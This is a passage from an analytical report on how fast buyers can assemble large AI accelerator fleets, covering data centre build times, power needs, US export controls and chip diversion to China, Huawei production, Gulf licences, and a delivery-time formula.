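Progress was steadier in 2026. On 10 September Oracle said that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with a combined 618 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the last two started running around 1 November, but it bases this only on the seven months a similar building took from the same stage. The most reliable recent figure is therefore the 764,000 H100e for September rather than the one million for November.

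How long New Carlisle took to build depends on the start date used. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) says that construction began in September 2024 and that seven buildings were running within seven months. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* shows Amazon clearing land from February 2024 and estimates that the seven buildings were operational in June 2025, 16 months later. Amazon did not report its count of about 500,000 Trainium2 chips at the site until that October.

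The figure of a million chips in March 2026 is less reliable because it is based on the site's estimated power. A million chips there and the 320,000 in Mississippi would make up almost all of the 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that Amazon had reported in February. Some of the newer buildings may have held a different chip, or may not have been full.

CoreWeave instead grew by filling many data centres at once. It added about 16,000 GPUs a month in 2024 and 21,000 a month in 2025, roughly half the average pace of Colossus 2 alone. Its larger sites have since grown faster. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave's site in Denton, Texas, grew from 40,000 H100e at the end of 2025 to about 130,000 in late February 2026, and expected it to reach 250,000 by the end of June. Another site, in Marble, North Carolina, had 79,000 in May.

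### Installation compared with construction

Once a hall has power and cooling, a company can fill it quickly. Nvidia says training on Colossus 1 began 19 days after the first rack arrived. In Epoch AI's timeline, the site went from 25,000 running chips to 100,000 in 22 days. At Abilene, Oracle began delivering GB200 racks in June 2025 and had about 50,000 of the chips running by late September, or around 17,000 a month. The GB200 was a newer and more complicated system than the H100 servers in Colossus 1, which may explain some of Abilene's slower pace.

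Epoch AI generally assumes one quarter between a chip's sale and its use, which fits the Abilene case. This assumption works only if the building is ready. At New Carlisle, the roof of Building 11 was complete in May 2025, but Epoch AI didn't count the building as operational until late December, seven and a half months later. For Building 16, the gap was about six months. During that time, Amazon had to install generators and electrical equipment as well as chips.

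Construction before the roof goes on takes even longer. Amazon plans another 14 buildings at New Carlisle, and some of their foundations were visible in May 2026. Epoch AI expects them to start running in March 2028, because the earlier buildings took a year and ten months from the same stage. A buyer that has chips but no hall could lose more than a year, compared with the weeks or months it loses when chips arrive late at a finished hall.

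### How much power the chips need

Dividing the IT power of these sites by their chip counts gives the power per accelerator, including its share of the power for servers and network equipment. The TPUv7 row uses Anthropic's Lake Mariner site, where Epoch AI estimates 125,600 TPUs and 210 megawatts.

| Accelerator | IT power per package | IT power per H100e | IT power for a million packages |
|---|---|---|---|
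| H100 or H200 | 1.4 kW | 1.4 kW | 1.4 GW |
| Trainium2 | 0.9 kW | 1.3 kW | 0.9 GW |
| TPUv7 | 1.7 kW | 0.7 kW | 1.7 GW |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 2.2 kW | 0.9 kW | 2.2 GW |
| Blackwell (GB300, or B300) | 2.3 kW | 0.9 kW | 2.3 GW |

A million B300s would therefore need about 2.3 gigawatts of IT power, almost twice as much as any existing site has. Epoch AI assumes that a whole site needs 1.2 times its IT power for hyperscalers and 1.4 times for most others, which gives 2.7 to 3.2 gigawatts. Land, buildings and electrical work would cost about $28 billion at Epoch AI's average of $12 billion per gigawatt.

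The rule of thumb that a whole site needs 2 kilowatts per accelerator is therefore too low for B300s, which need closer to 3 kilowatts. At 3 kilowatts each, the 37 gigawatts of data centres that Nomura considers confirmed or on schedule would hold about 12 million accelerators, rather than 18 million.

Newer chips need less power for the same amount of computing. A buyer with 200 megawatts of IT power could run about 144,000 H100s. The same power could run about 88,000 B300s, which have the computing power of 220,000 H100s. When power is the main limit, waiting for a newer chip can be better than filling the site with an older one.

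### Finding the power

A large new site normally depends on the local utility to build lines and substations, and other customers may be waiting for the same work. Abilene avoided part of that wait because it had had a 200-megawatt substation since 2022, two years before Oracle's developer started clearing land. An expansion in 2024 gave that substation enough capacity for the first two buildings. A second substation, of 1 gigawatt, was only nearing completion in January 2026. The site uses gas turbines as well as the grid, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand*.

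The Memphis grid could not supply enough electricity for Colossus 2. 24.KG reports that xAI bought a mothballed power station from Duke Energy in Mississippi and ordered another plant from abroad, because equipment was scarce in the United States. Tom's Hardware reports that by November 2026 the company had 89 turbines, with a capacity of about 2.5 gigawatts, and 1,377 large Tesla batteries to smooth out changes in demand. Analysts it cites say that SpaceX now starts new buildings well before it decides how to power them.

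This approach is fast but could leave the site short of power. Emissions rules will eventually limit SpaceX to running about 1.24 gigawatts of its own turbines, and the company has promised Mississippi to phase out the temporary ones by July 2027. The permitted turbines alone could barely power the IT equipment already at Colossus 2, even without cooling. SpaceX is counting on another 1.2 gigawatts from the grid, and if that connection is late, it may have to switch off chips it has already installed.

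Local opposition could make that problem arrive sooner. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, is suing over the turbines in Southaven, alleging that the company illegally installed and ran 57 of them and that they emit nitrogen oxides and formaldehyde. ServerNews reports that SpaceX failed to get the case dismissed. Mississippi's environmental regulator has separately sought about $6.1 million in penalties, saying that building work at three sites began before a storm-water permit covered them. Those penalties are tiny for a data centre that cost almost $36 billion, but a court order to shut down the turbines would be much more serious because the company has no quick replacement for them.

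### Whether power now limits buyers more than chips

Tom's Hardware describes power as one of the biggest problems for new data centres, and says that obtaining GPUs is no longer the hardest part for Musk. Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories* also reports that power infrastructure is lagging behind demand for computing. CoreWeave had an estimated 79,000 GPUs waiting for power at the end of 2025, equal to about 16% of its fleet.

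The evidence from Abilene points the other way. Where's Your Ed At's *Where are all the data centers*, which is critical of the industry's plans, reports that a third building there was complete but contained hardly any equipment. Epoch AI's images from March 2026 also fit this account, since buildings 3 and 4 and the on-site power plant looked finished, but the chips probably weren't running until May. Power doesn't seem to have caused the delay. Oracle may have been waiting for chips, or technicians may still have been working inside.

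Delivering a gigawatt to one place by a particular date is harder than finding enough electricity in the United States as a whole. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimated that American AI data centres would need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, and that 30 gigawatts is about 5% of the country's generation. That estimate now looks low, because the 99 sites in Epoch's database, most of them American, already have a capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, and Epoch thinks they represent only about 45% of the world's AI computing power (with an interval from 30% to 78%). But even 60 gigawatts, twice the upper estimate, would be only about a tenth of American generation.

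Unused accelerators would be better evidence of a shortage of powered halls than high rental prices, which would also rise if chips were scarce. CoreWeave's figures show that some accelerators were piling up unused, but Nvidia still couldn't meet demand in late 2026. If most buyers had nowhere to put their chips, some would probably have given up their places in the queue.

The supply of chips therefore still seems to limit how many the industry can use in total, while access to power often determines which company can use them and when. Power could become the limit on the total as shipments grow. The roughly 7 million accelerators that Nvidia is likely to ship in its current financial year would need about 15 gigawatts of IT power at 2.2 kilowatts each, or close to 20 gigawatts with cooling. A newcomer without a site already has to wait longer for power and construction than for chips.

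### Why most buyers would be slower

These projects are well known because they were unusually large or fast. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that the very large sites in Epoch AI's database take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Even that range leaves out many failures, because Epoch includes a planned site only if construction has started and completion looks likely.

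*Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), by SynMax, which sells satellite data, has the same limitation. It covers 138 American projects and finds that construction times have fallen by five months, but only for projects that break ground. The sample excludes projects that never get a permit, a grid connection or a loan, so they don't lower the average speed.

Plans can also change after work starts. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts, and Microsoft took over the adjacent site. In Epoch AI's data from mid-2026, Abilene was the only one of eight Stargate sites with running chips. Most of the others had been under construction for less than a year, so the lack of running chips doesn't mean they had failed. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, for example, reports that land clearing at the Texas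 site began in August 2025 and that workers were still putting up steel frames the following April. Epoch AI expected the site's first chips to be running in January 2027, 17 months after clearing began, which is about as long as Abilene took.

xAI's speed will be particularly hard to copy. The company found large empty buildings, had Nvidia as an investor, spent billions of dollars before it had much revenue, and ran gas turbines whose legality a court is still considering. Another buyer might manage one or two of these, but without a suitable building and an early source of power, the 16 months at Abilene and New Carlisle are a better guide than the 122 days in Memphis.

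## Evidence from buyers under export controls

A company with the money, a finished building and enough power may still be unable to buy accelerators because a government won't permit the sale. China is the best-documented case. Chinese companies have bought AI chips that US rules allowed, restricted models that traders smuggled in, and chips made in China. The volumes suggest how fast buyers can gather accelerators when the largest sellers can't supply them freely.

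### Which chips were legal, and when

The United States announced its first broad controls on AI chip exports to China in October 2022. They covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, so Nvidia designed two replacements, the A800 and H800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. A year later the US tightened the limits to include these chips. Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that the 2023 rules also covered parts of the Middle East and the overseas operations of Chinese companies. Nvidia then designed the H20, which is far slower than an H100.

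| Date | Change | Main Nvidia chips open to Chinese buyers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First US controls | A800, H800 |
| October 2023 | US lowers the limits | H20, from 2024 |
| April 2025 | US requires a licence for the H20 | None |
| July 2025 | US lifts the H20 restriction, then China restricts imports | H20 on paper, few in practice |
| January 2026 | US considers H200 licences case by case | H200, with approval from both governments |
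| November 2026 | Nvidia stops shipping the H200, and the US restricts remote access | None of the H20 or H200 class |

Each product was freely available for little more than a year, and an accelerator takes about half a year to make. Chinese companies therefore had good reason to buy early and in bulk, since any that waited for a better chip risked getting nothing.

The November 2026 rule also limits renting. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, said the rule was meant to stop companies getting around the restrictions through data centres in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sellers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide companies based in China with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's trillions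 of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

Data centres already above that level have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the US.

### Legal purchases before the H200

Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about a million GPUs to China in 2024. The paper describes most of them as H800s and H20s, but the H800 could no longer be legally sold to China by then, so nearly all were probably H20s.

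By the time the US restricted the H20 in April 2025, Chinese companies had imported almost $18 billion worth, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Their combined computing power was only about 220,000 H100e. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's 8-bit speed, which gives the number of chips:

220,000 ÷ 0.15 = about 1.5 million H20s

The average price was therefore around $12,000 per chip, or $82,000 per H100e. Buyers elsewhere paid $13,000 to $17,000 per H100e for a GB200, so Chinese companies paid several times the usual price for the same arithmetic performance. The comparison slightly understates the H20's value, because H100e don't count its memory, which is larger and faster than the H100's.

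Epoch AI's median estimate for all official Nvidia sales to China since 2022 is 400,000 H100e. The A100, A800 and H800 account for about 180,000 of that, and the H20 for the rest. The estimate for the three older chips is less certain because Nvidia never published its revenue from the A800 or H800. Epoch AI infers A800 and H800 sales from Nvidia's total sales to China, and assumes that Chinese customers bought 10% to 20% of all A100s before the controls began.

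A million H20s in a year is more than 80,000 a month, about twice the average rate at which xAI added Blackwells at Colossus 2. But dozens of Chinese companies shared the H20s, and each chip had about 6% of a Blackwell's computing power. A seller can therefore deliver a very large number of permitted chips quickly, even if the buyers gain only modest computing power.

### The H200, from approval to import

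On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls the H200 the most powerful AI chip the US had ever approved for sale there. The formal rule followed in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists its conditions: a laboratory in the US had to test the chips, exports couldn't reduce the production capacity available to American customers, and shipments to China couldn't exceed half the quantity that American customers received. Chips that passed through the US on their way to China also faced a 25% tariff.

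The number of chips fell at every later step. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced the release of normally confidential licensing data covering December 2025 to May 2026.

| Stage | H200s and similar AMD chips |
|---|---|
| Companies asked to ship | 3.4 million |
| US government approved | 879,868 |
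| Customers had received by May 2026 | None |
| US exports by mid-July 2026 | "Minimal", according to a US official |
| Nvidia sold, August to October 2026 | About 80,000 to 110,000, estimated from revenue |

According to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026), the US cleared Nvidia to ship 75,000 H200s each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and AMD to ship similar quantities of its own chips to subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* gives smaller totals for Baidu (43,000) and the carmaker BYD (4,000). If Nvidia and AMD had delivered every approved chip, the chips would have provided more than twice the computing power of all Nvidia's official sales to China since 2022.

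Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that about ten companies had clearance by May but none had received chips. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

China then imposed its own limits. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries reached the country in August, and that each company had to keep most of its US-approved allowance outside the mainland. The Information had reported in July that China might admit fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, mainly for training models. Officials wanted companies to run their models on Chinese chips.

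In the quarter to October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. At $22,000 to $30,000 per H200, that revenue corresponds to 80,000 to 110,000 chips, or fewer if Nvidia charged Chinese customers more. On 17 November the company said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped these shipments and left them out of its sales forecast.

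Two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter the mainland (CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). Nvidia can't have sold all of them in the October quarter, because $2.4 billion would then be only $4,000 per chip. Most may still belong to Nvidia, which had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. But US law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so Nvidia would have needed export licences to move them there. AMD's known approvals cover about 225,000 chips, which leaves approvals for at most 655,000 Nvidia chips up to May. Moving 600,000 would have required nearly all of those approvals, or more obtained later, so the figure is possible but may be too high.

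Far fewer chips reached users. CNA's sources said that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each. The first known deliveries came eight months after the US announcement, even though Nvidia already had the chips. Negotiating the licence conditions took some of that time. According to a House committee summary reported in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026), the Commerce Department shared its draft conditions with Nvidia in early 2026, and Nvidia then asked Chinese customers for comments.

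Prices in China suggest demand remained strong. By the end of October, sellers on the unofficial market were asking over 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is more than $110,000 per chip, at least four times what Nvidia's ordinary customers paid in 2025.

CNA also reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with US rules, at a total list price of over $35 billion. That is just under $12,000 each, close to the average price of an H20. These figures are for orders, which can differ widely from deliveries, as they did for the H200.

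### Chips diverted despite the controls

Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents reached China in breach of US export controls in 2024 and 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. The median is about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and slightly more than xAI had then. It also exceeds Epoch AI's estimate of everything Chinese customers have bought from Nvidia through official channels since 2022.

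Epoch AI uses two methods to reach its estimate. The first adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing or were sent to China, a total of about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for almost nine tenths of that computing power. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Supermicro over an alleged scheme to divert $2.5 billion of technology to China, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100e. The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them at the data centres it checked.

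Both allegations could overstate what reached China. The Supermicro indictment says explicitly that $510 million of servers arrived there, although it also claims that most of the servers involved did. Nobody has shown where Megaspeed's missing chips are, so Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of them went to China.

The model then adjusts for undiscovered cases. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and reporters find between 10% and 80% of diverted chips, with a median of 25%. Each known chip represents 1.25 chips in total if they find 80%, and ten if they find 10%, so this assumption alone can change the result eightfold. No one has measured the detection rate for AI chips, so Epoch AI bases the assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

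The other approach starts from sellers inside China:

chips per year = number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of chips that pass through such sellers

For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that 38 to 150 sellers each handled between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and that about 82% of diverted chips passed through them. Taking mid-range values, 75 sellers handling 1,600 chips each would account for 120,000 chips, which implies a total of just under 150,000 diverted chips. The range is wide because a few very large sellers could account for most of the trade, and reporters have spoken to only a small number of sellers.

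| Approach | Median, 2024 and 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chips missing outside China | 530,000 H100e | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Sales inside China | 700,000 H100e | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined interval is narrower than either of the others because Epoch AI averages random draws from the two models, so a high result from one often offsets a low result from the other. This is reasonable if the models' errors are independent, but some of the same cases appear in both, and some of the chips that reporters saw on sale in China may be the ones in the Supermicro indictment. The true uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat larger than the combined interval suggests.

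Trade records provide a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference was all AI servers, at $30,000 to $40,000 per accelerator, it would represent 80,000 to 107,000 chips. Some of the servers may not have been AI servers, and countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons. But the gap covers China's trade with only one country, and it already makes the bottom of Epoch AI's range look more likely to be too low than too high.

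### How fast diverted chips arrived

Epoch AI's median estimate is that the illegal market supplied 280,000 chips in 2025, or about 23,000 a month. CoreWeave, one of Nvidia's favoured customers, added around 21,000 a month that year. The illegal market therefore seems to have supplied chips about as quickly as CoreWeave installed them.

The comparison overstates how many chips one buyer could get on the illegal market, because the chips went to many buyers. Sellers told The New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and one described an order of 2,000. The largest single sale in Epoch AI's list of cases inside China involved a few thousand chips. A buyer who wanted 100,000 in one cluster would have had to combine dozens of purchases that size or find a supplier on the scale alleged in the Supermicro case. Public evidence doesn't show whether any Chinese company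 has done either.

The flow of restricted chips into China also reacts quickly to changes in the rules. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of these chips entered China in roughly three months after the US stopped H20 sales in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that this was about 24,000 chips, with the then-new B200 providing more than half of their computing power. Sales of restricted chips seemed to slow when the US allowed H20 sales again, but Epoch AI doesn't know whether they recovered after China discouraged companies from buying the H20.

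### Earlier estimates and Nvidia's position

The main earlier estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) estimates that 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024. The researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS (2025) calls these data "patchy and likely unreliable". Sellers can easily exaggerate their stock, and several may advertise the same servers.

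The table gives medians, with 90% intervals in brackets. The ChinaTalk figures come from the newsletter's analyst Aqib Zakaria, who projected forward from the CNAS estimate for 2024.

| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | H100e, both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | as CNAS | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
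| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

In H100e, Epoch AI's total is about 50% higher than ChinaTalk's, but their chip counts are closer. Much of the difference arises because Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips in 2025 were Blackwells, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumed. The agreement on chip counts is weaker support than it appears, because Epoch AI based its estimate of sales inside China on the CNAS method.

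Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, said for years that there was no evidence of chips being diverted to China. The Supermicro charges made that position hard to defend, although the court has yet to decide the case. Business Standard notes that Nvidia's supporters make a milder claim, that the company may not have had verified evidence and can't follow every product after the sale. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. It has also built optional software that can indicate which country a chip is in, but it opposes a bill that would make location checks compulsory. If Congress passes the bill, estimates of diverted chips could become much more precise.

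### Chinese production

Chinese companies can also buy from Huawei, Cambricon and other domestic designers without American permission, but these chips depend on factories and memory that US controls restrict.

Even estimates of Huawei's past production differ. For 2024, Epoch AI cites a report that Huawei made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs, while estimates of its total Ascend production are around 450,000. In June 2025, Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, whereas SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000.

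The two 2025 figures may measure different things. The Commerce Department assessed how much Huawei could produce, and may have counted only chips with dies made in Chinese factories. SemiAnalysis included packages Huawei could assemble from dies TSMC had made earlier. A company with a large stock of dies can ship far more accelerators for a year or two than its factories could sustain.

Epoch AI's totals fit the higher number. It estimates that 300,000 H100e would be about a quarter of the computing power China obtained from legal imports and domestic production, so those two sources together would have provided roughly 1.2 million H100e. Subtracting the 400,000 that Nvidia sold officially leaves about 800,000 from Chinese-made chips. Huawei's 450,000 chips in 2024, at about a third of an H100 each, and 800,000 in 2025, at 0.8 each, would provide about 790,000.

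If Huawei made only 200,000 chips in 2025, other Chinese designers would have had to supply about 500,000 H100e to reach Epoch AI's total. That is equivalent to nearly 2 million of Cambricon's Siyuan 590s, which seems far too many. But this doesn't settle the dispute over Huawei's output, because Epoch AI used an estimate of that output to calculate its total.

DIGITIMES forecasts 2.1 million Huawei accelerators for 2027, 75% more than in 2026, according to 聯合新聞網. If each were as fast as a 910C, they would add about 1.7 million H100e, more than twice Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips diverted in 2024 and 2025. If Huawei can get the parts, domestic production would then be China's largest source by a wide margin.

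Memory supply is one obstacle. A 910C uses eight stacks of HBM, so 2.1 million similar chips would need almost 17 million stacks. The 7 million that Samsung shipped to China in December 2024 would be enough for fewer than 900,000 chips, even if Huawei had received all of them and used none since. Meeting the forecast would therefore require a large new supply, mostly from Chinese memory makers that are still learning to produce HBM in volume.

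Yield is the other. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, makes Huawei's dies without the most advanced lithography machines, which tends to raise the number of defects. Suppose that each accelerator needs two dies and that 80 dies fit on a wafer:

| Share of dies that work | Good dies per wafer | Wafers needed for 2.1 million accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 263,000 |
| 40% | 32 | 131,000 |
| 60% | 48 | 88,000 |

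These yields are illustrative. Raising the yield from 20% to 40% would double Huawei's output without any new machines, so forecasts for Chinese production can change faster, and be wrong by more, than forecasts for TSMC, whose yields are already high. McGuire, a former US official who favours strict controls, argues that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia. Even 1.7 million H100e is less than a tenth of what Nvidia is likely to ship in its current financial year.

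### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

State-backed companies in the Gulf have plenty of money and can offer land and energy. But since the 2023 rules they have needed American licences for advanced accelerators, even though the US regards their governments as partners.

Plans for very large chip imports followed Donald Trump's visit to Saudi Arabia and the UAE in May 2025. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. About a fifth would go to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and the rest to American companies building data centres in the UAE. Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced that it would buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s.

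The licences came later and were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each.

| Buyer | Announced | Licensed by November 2025 | Installed by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | About 100,000 a year | Up to 35,000 | None under this licence |
| Humain | Several hundred thousand over five years | Up to 35,000 | None under this licence |
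| Microsoft, in the UAE | $15.2 billion of spending, 2023 to 2029 | About 26,000 H100e | About 7,000 H100e |

G42's licence came six months after the announcement and covered about a third of one year's planned purchases. Neither company could have received its licensed chips earlier by paying more. At 2.3 kilowatts of IT power per chip, 35,000 GB300s need about 80 megawatts. The first phase of the planned data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi was to have 200 megawatts, so the chips covered by G42's licence would not have filled it on their own.

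Microsoft got chips into the UAE sooner. It reported that it already had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the country and had received licences in September 2025 for another 60,400. The table converts these figures to H100 equivalents using 8-bit speed, at which an A100 is just under a third as fast as an H100. Microsoft had agreed to strict security conditions and continued to operate the chips itself. A Gulf company that wants computing power quickly may therefore do better to rent it from a licensed American cloud company than to apply for its own licence.

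A licence for 35,000 GB300s still allows a substantial cluster of almost 90,000 H100e, nearly as many as Colossus 1 had in September 2024. But a fleet of a million accelerators would take almost 30 such licences, or a much larger approval than either company received in 2025. The US can also change the terms while a data centre is under construction. The November 2026 rule restored licence requirements for a group of countries that includes the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and Morrison Foerster notes that parts of the earlier system had been legally unclear since May 2025.

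## Calculations of how long a new buyer would need

A short formula gives the time a buyer needs to assemble a large cluster once it has permission to import chips. The formula combines how long the buyer waits for its first usable delivery, what share of supply it then gets, and how fast supply grows.

### The formula

Suppose a buyer wants N accelerators. When its deliveries begin, sellers are shipping S accelerators a year, and this rate grows continuously at rate g, so after t years it has reached S × e^(gt). The buyer gets a constant share, s, of all shipments. Adding up its deliveries and solving for t takes two lines:

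N = sS × (e^(gt) − 1) ÷ g

t = (1 ÷ g) × ln(1 + gN ÷ (sS))

The total time from the order is T = L + t, where L is the delay in years before the buyer can use its first delivery. Without growth, t = N ÷ (sS).

These calculations use DIGITIMES' original growth forecasts for 2027, which 聯合新聞網 reports as 64.5% for all high-end accelerators and 18.2% for Nvidia. These correspond to continuous growth rates of 0.50 and 0.167 per year. The starting shipment rates are the 2026 totals.

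| Buyer's share | Years to receive 1 million, all accelerators (S = 15.8 million, g = 0.50) | Years to receive 1 million, Nvidia only (S = 7.7 million, g = 0.167) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| 3% | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 0.55 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The results for small shares depend heavily on the growth forecast. At 1% of all supply, buying a million accelerators would take 6.3 years without growth, more than twice as long as in the table. At 10%, growth shortens the time by only about a month. DIGITIMES has since cut its 2027 forecast for Nvidia, which lowers g to 0.11 and lengthens the 3% case from 3.3 years to 3.5.

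xAI's record suggests that 3% of all accelerators is a high share for a newcomer. Its two Colossus sites had about 780,000 accelerators running in September 2026, 29 months after work began on the first. The whole industry shipped roughly 27 million high-end accelerators in that time, so xAI obtained just under 3%. A 10% share would be 1.6 million a year, or 44% of what is left after the large American and Chinese clouds have taken theirs.

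For most newcomers, the Nvidia column is more realistic, because the total for all accelerators includes many chips they can't easily buy, such as Trainium chips and most TPUs.

Package counts also don't reflect that accelerators are getting faster. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a continuous rate of 0.92. If that growth continues and the industry ships 32 million H100e in 2026, a buyer with 3% would receive 1 million H100e in under nine months and 2.5 million, the equivalent of a million Blackwells, in 1.3 years.

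### The wait before the first delivery

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long each step takes:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Renting GPUs, for less than $30 million | almost none |
| Buying tens of thousands of GPUs | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or its power plant | 2 to 3 years |
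| Upgrading a chip factory | about 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

A buyer can order chips while builders work on the site, so L is roughly the longer of the two waits plus the time to install the first racks. CoreWeave's figure for installation time fell from about three months in May 2025 to weeks by the end of that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). For a buyer with a powered hall, L could be around six months. The Colossus sites, which reused existing buildings, took four and eight months, and the projects that started with bare land took about 16 months.

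Supply also grows during the wait. The 2026 total is roughly the annual rate in the middle of that year, so for a buyer that starts later, S becomes S × e^(gd), where d is the number of years since mid-2026. Suppose a buyer orders at the end of 2026 and can use its first delivery a year later. With a 3% share, it would then get a million accelerators in another 0.8 years if it could buy from every designer, or in another 2.7 years if it could buy only from Nvidia.

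That calculation assumes growth continues in 2028, which Nomura doubts. If the industry's output stayed at DIGITIMES' 2027 figure of 26 million, the buyer would need 1.3 years instead of 0.8.

Epoch AI's lead-time study also predicts that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to a project, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from 2030 to around 2035. So far the slowdown is hard to see. The study allows two to three years for a site costing $10 billion to $30 billion, yet Colossus 2, which cost more than that, had over a million H100e running 16 months after work began. However, the study measures the time until a company releases a new AI model, not just until the chips are running.

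### Which limit binds at each size

Power and money can limit a buyer even when chips are available. The table compares three fleet sizes, with power and cost calculated for B300s. The installation row assumes that one project adds 39,000 accelerators a month, the average for Colossus 2.

| | 100,000 | 1 million | 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries, 3% of all supply | 0.2 years | 1.4 years | 3.7 years |
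| Deliveries, 10% of all supply | 3 weeks | 0.55 years | 1.9 years |
| Deliveries, 3% of Nvidia's supply | 0.4 years | 3.3 years | 9.2 years |
| Deliveries, 10% of Nvidia's supply | 7 weeks | 1.2 years | 4.4 years |
| Installation at Colossus 2's pace | 0.2 years | 2.1 years | 11 years |
| Power for the whole site | about 0.3 GW | 2.7 to 3.2 GW | 14 to 16 GW |
| Cost | $8 billion to $15 billion | $80 billion to $150 billion | $400 billion to $750 billion |

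The lower cost assumes about $45,000 per accelerator, plus $10,000 for networking and $28,000 for land, buildings and electrical work. The higher cost applies the industry's estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt to a site that needs 3 kilowatts per accelerator. Amazon's New Carlisle site provides a check. Epoch AI estimates its capital cost at $35 billion for roughly 700,000 H100e. At that rate, the equivalent of a million B300s would cost $125 billion.

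For 100,000 accelerators, the site is usually the main limit. A buyer with 3% of Nvidia's supply would receive them in five months, but almost any builder would need longer than that to prepare a hall. A buyer that already has a hall is limited more by its place in Nvidia's queue.

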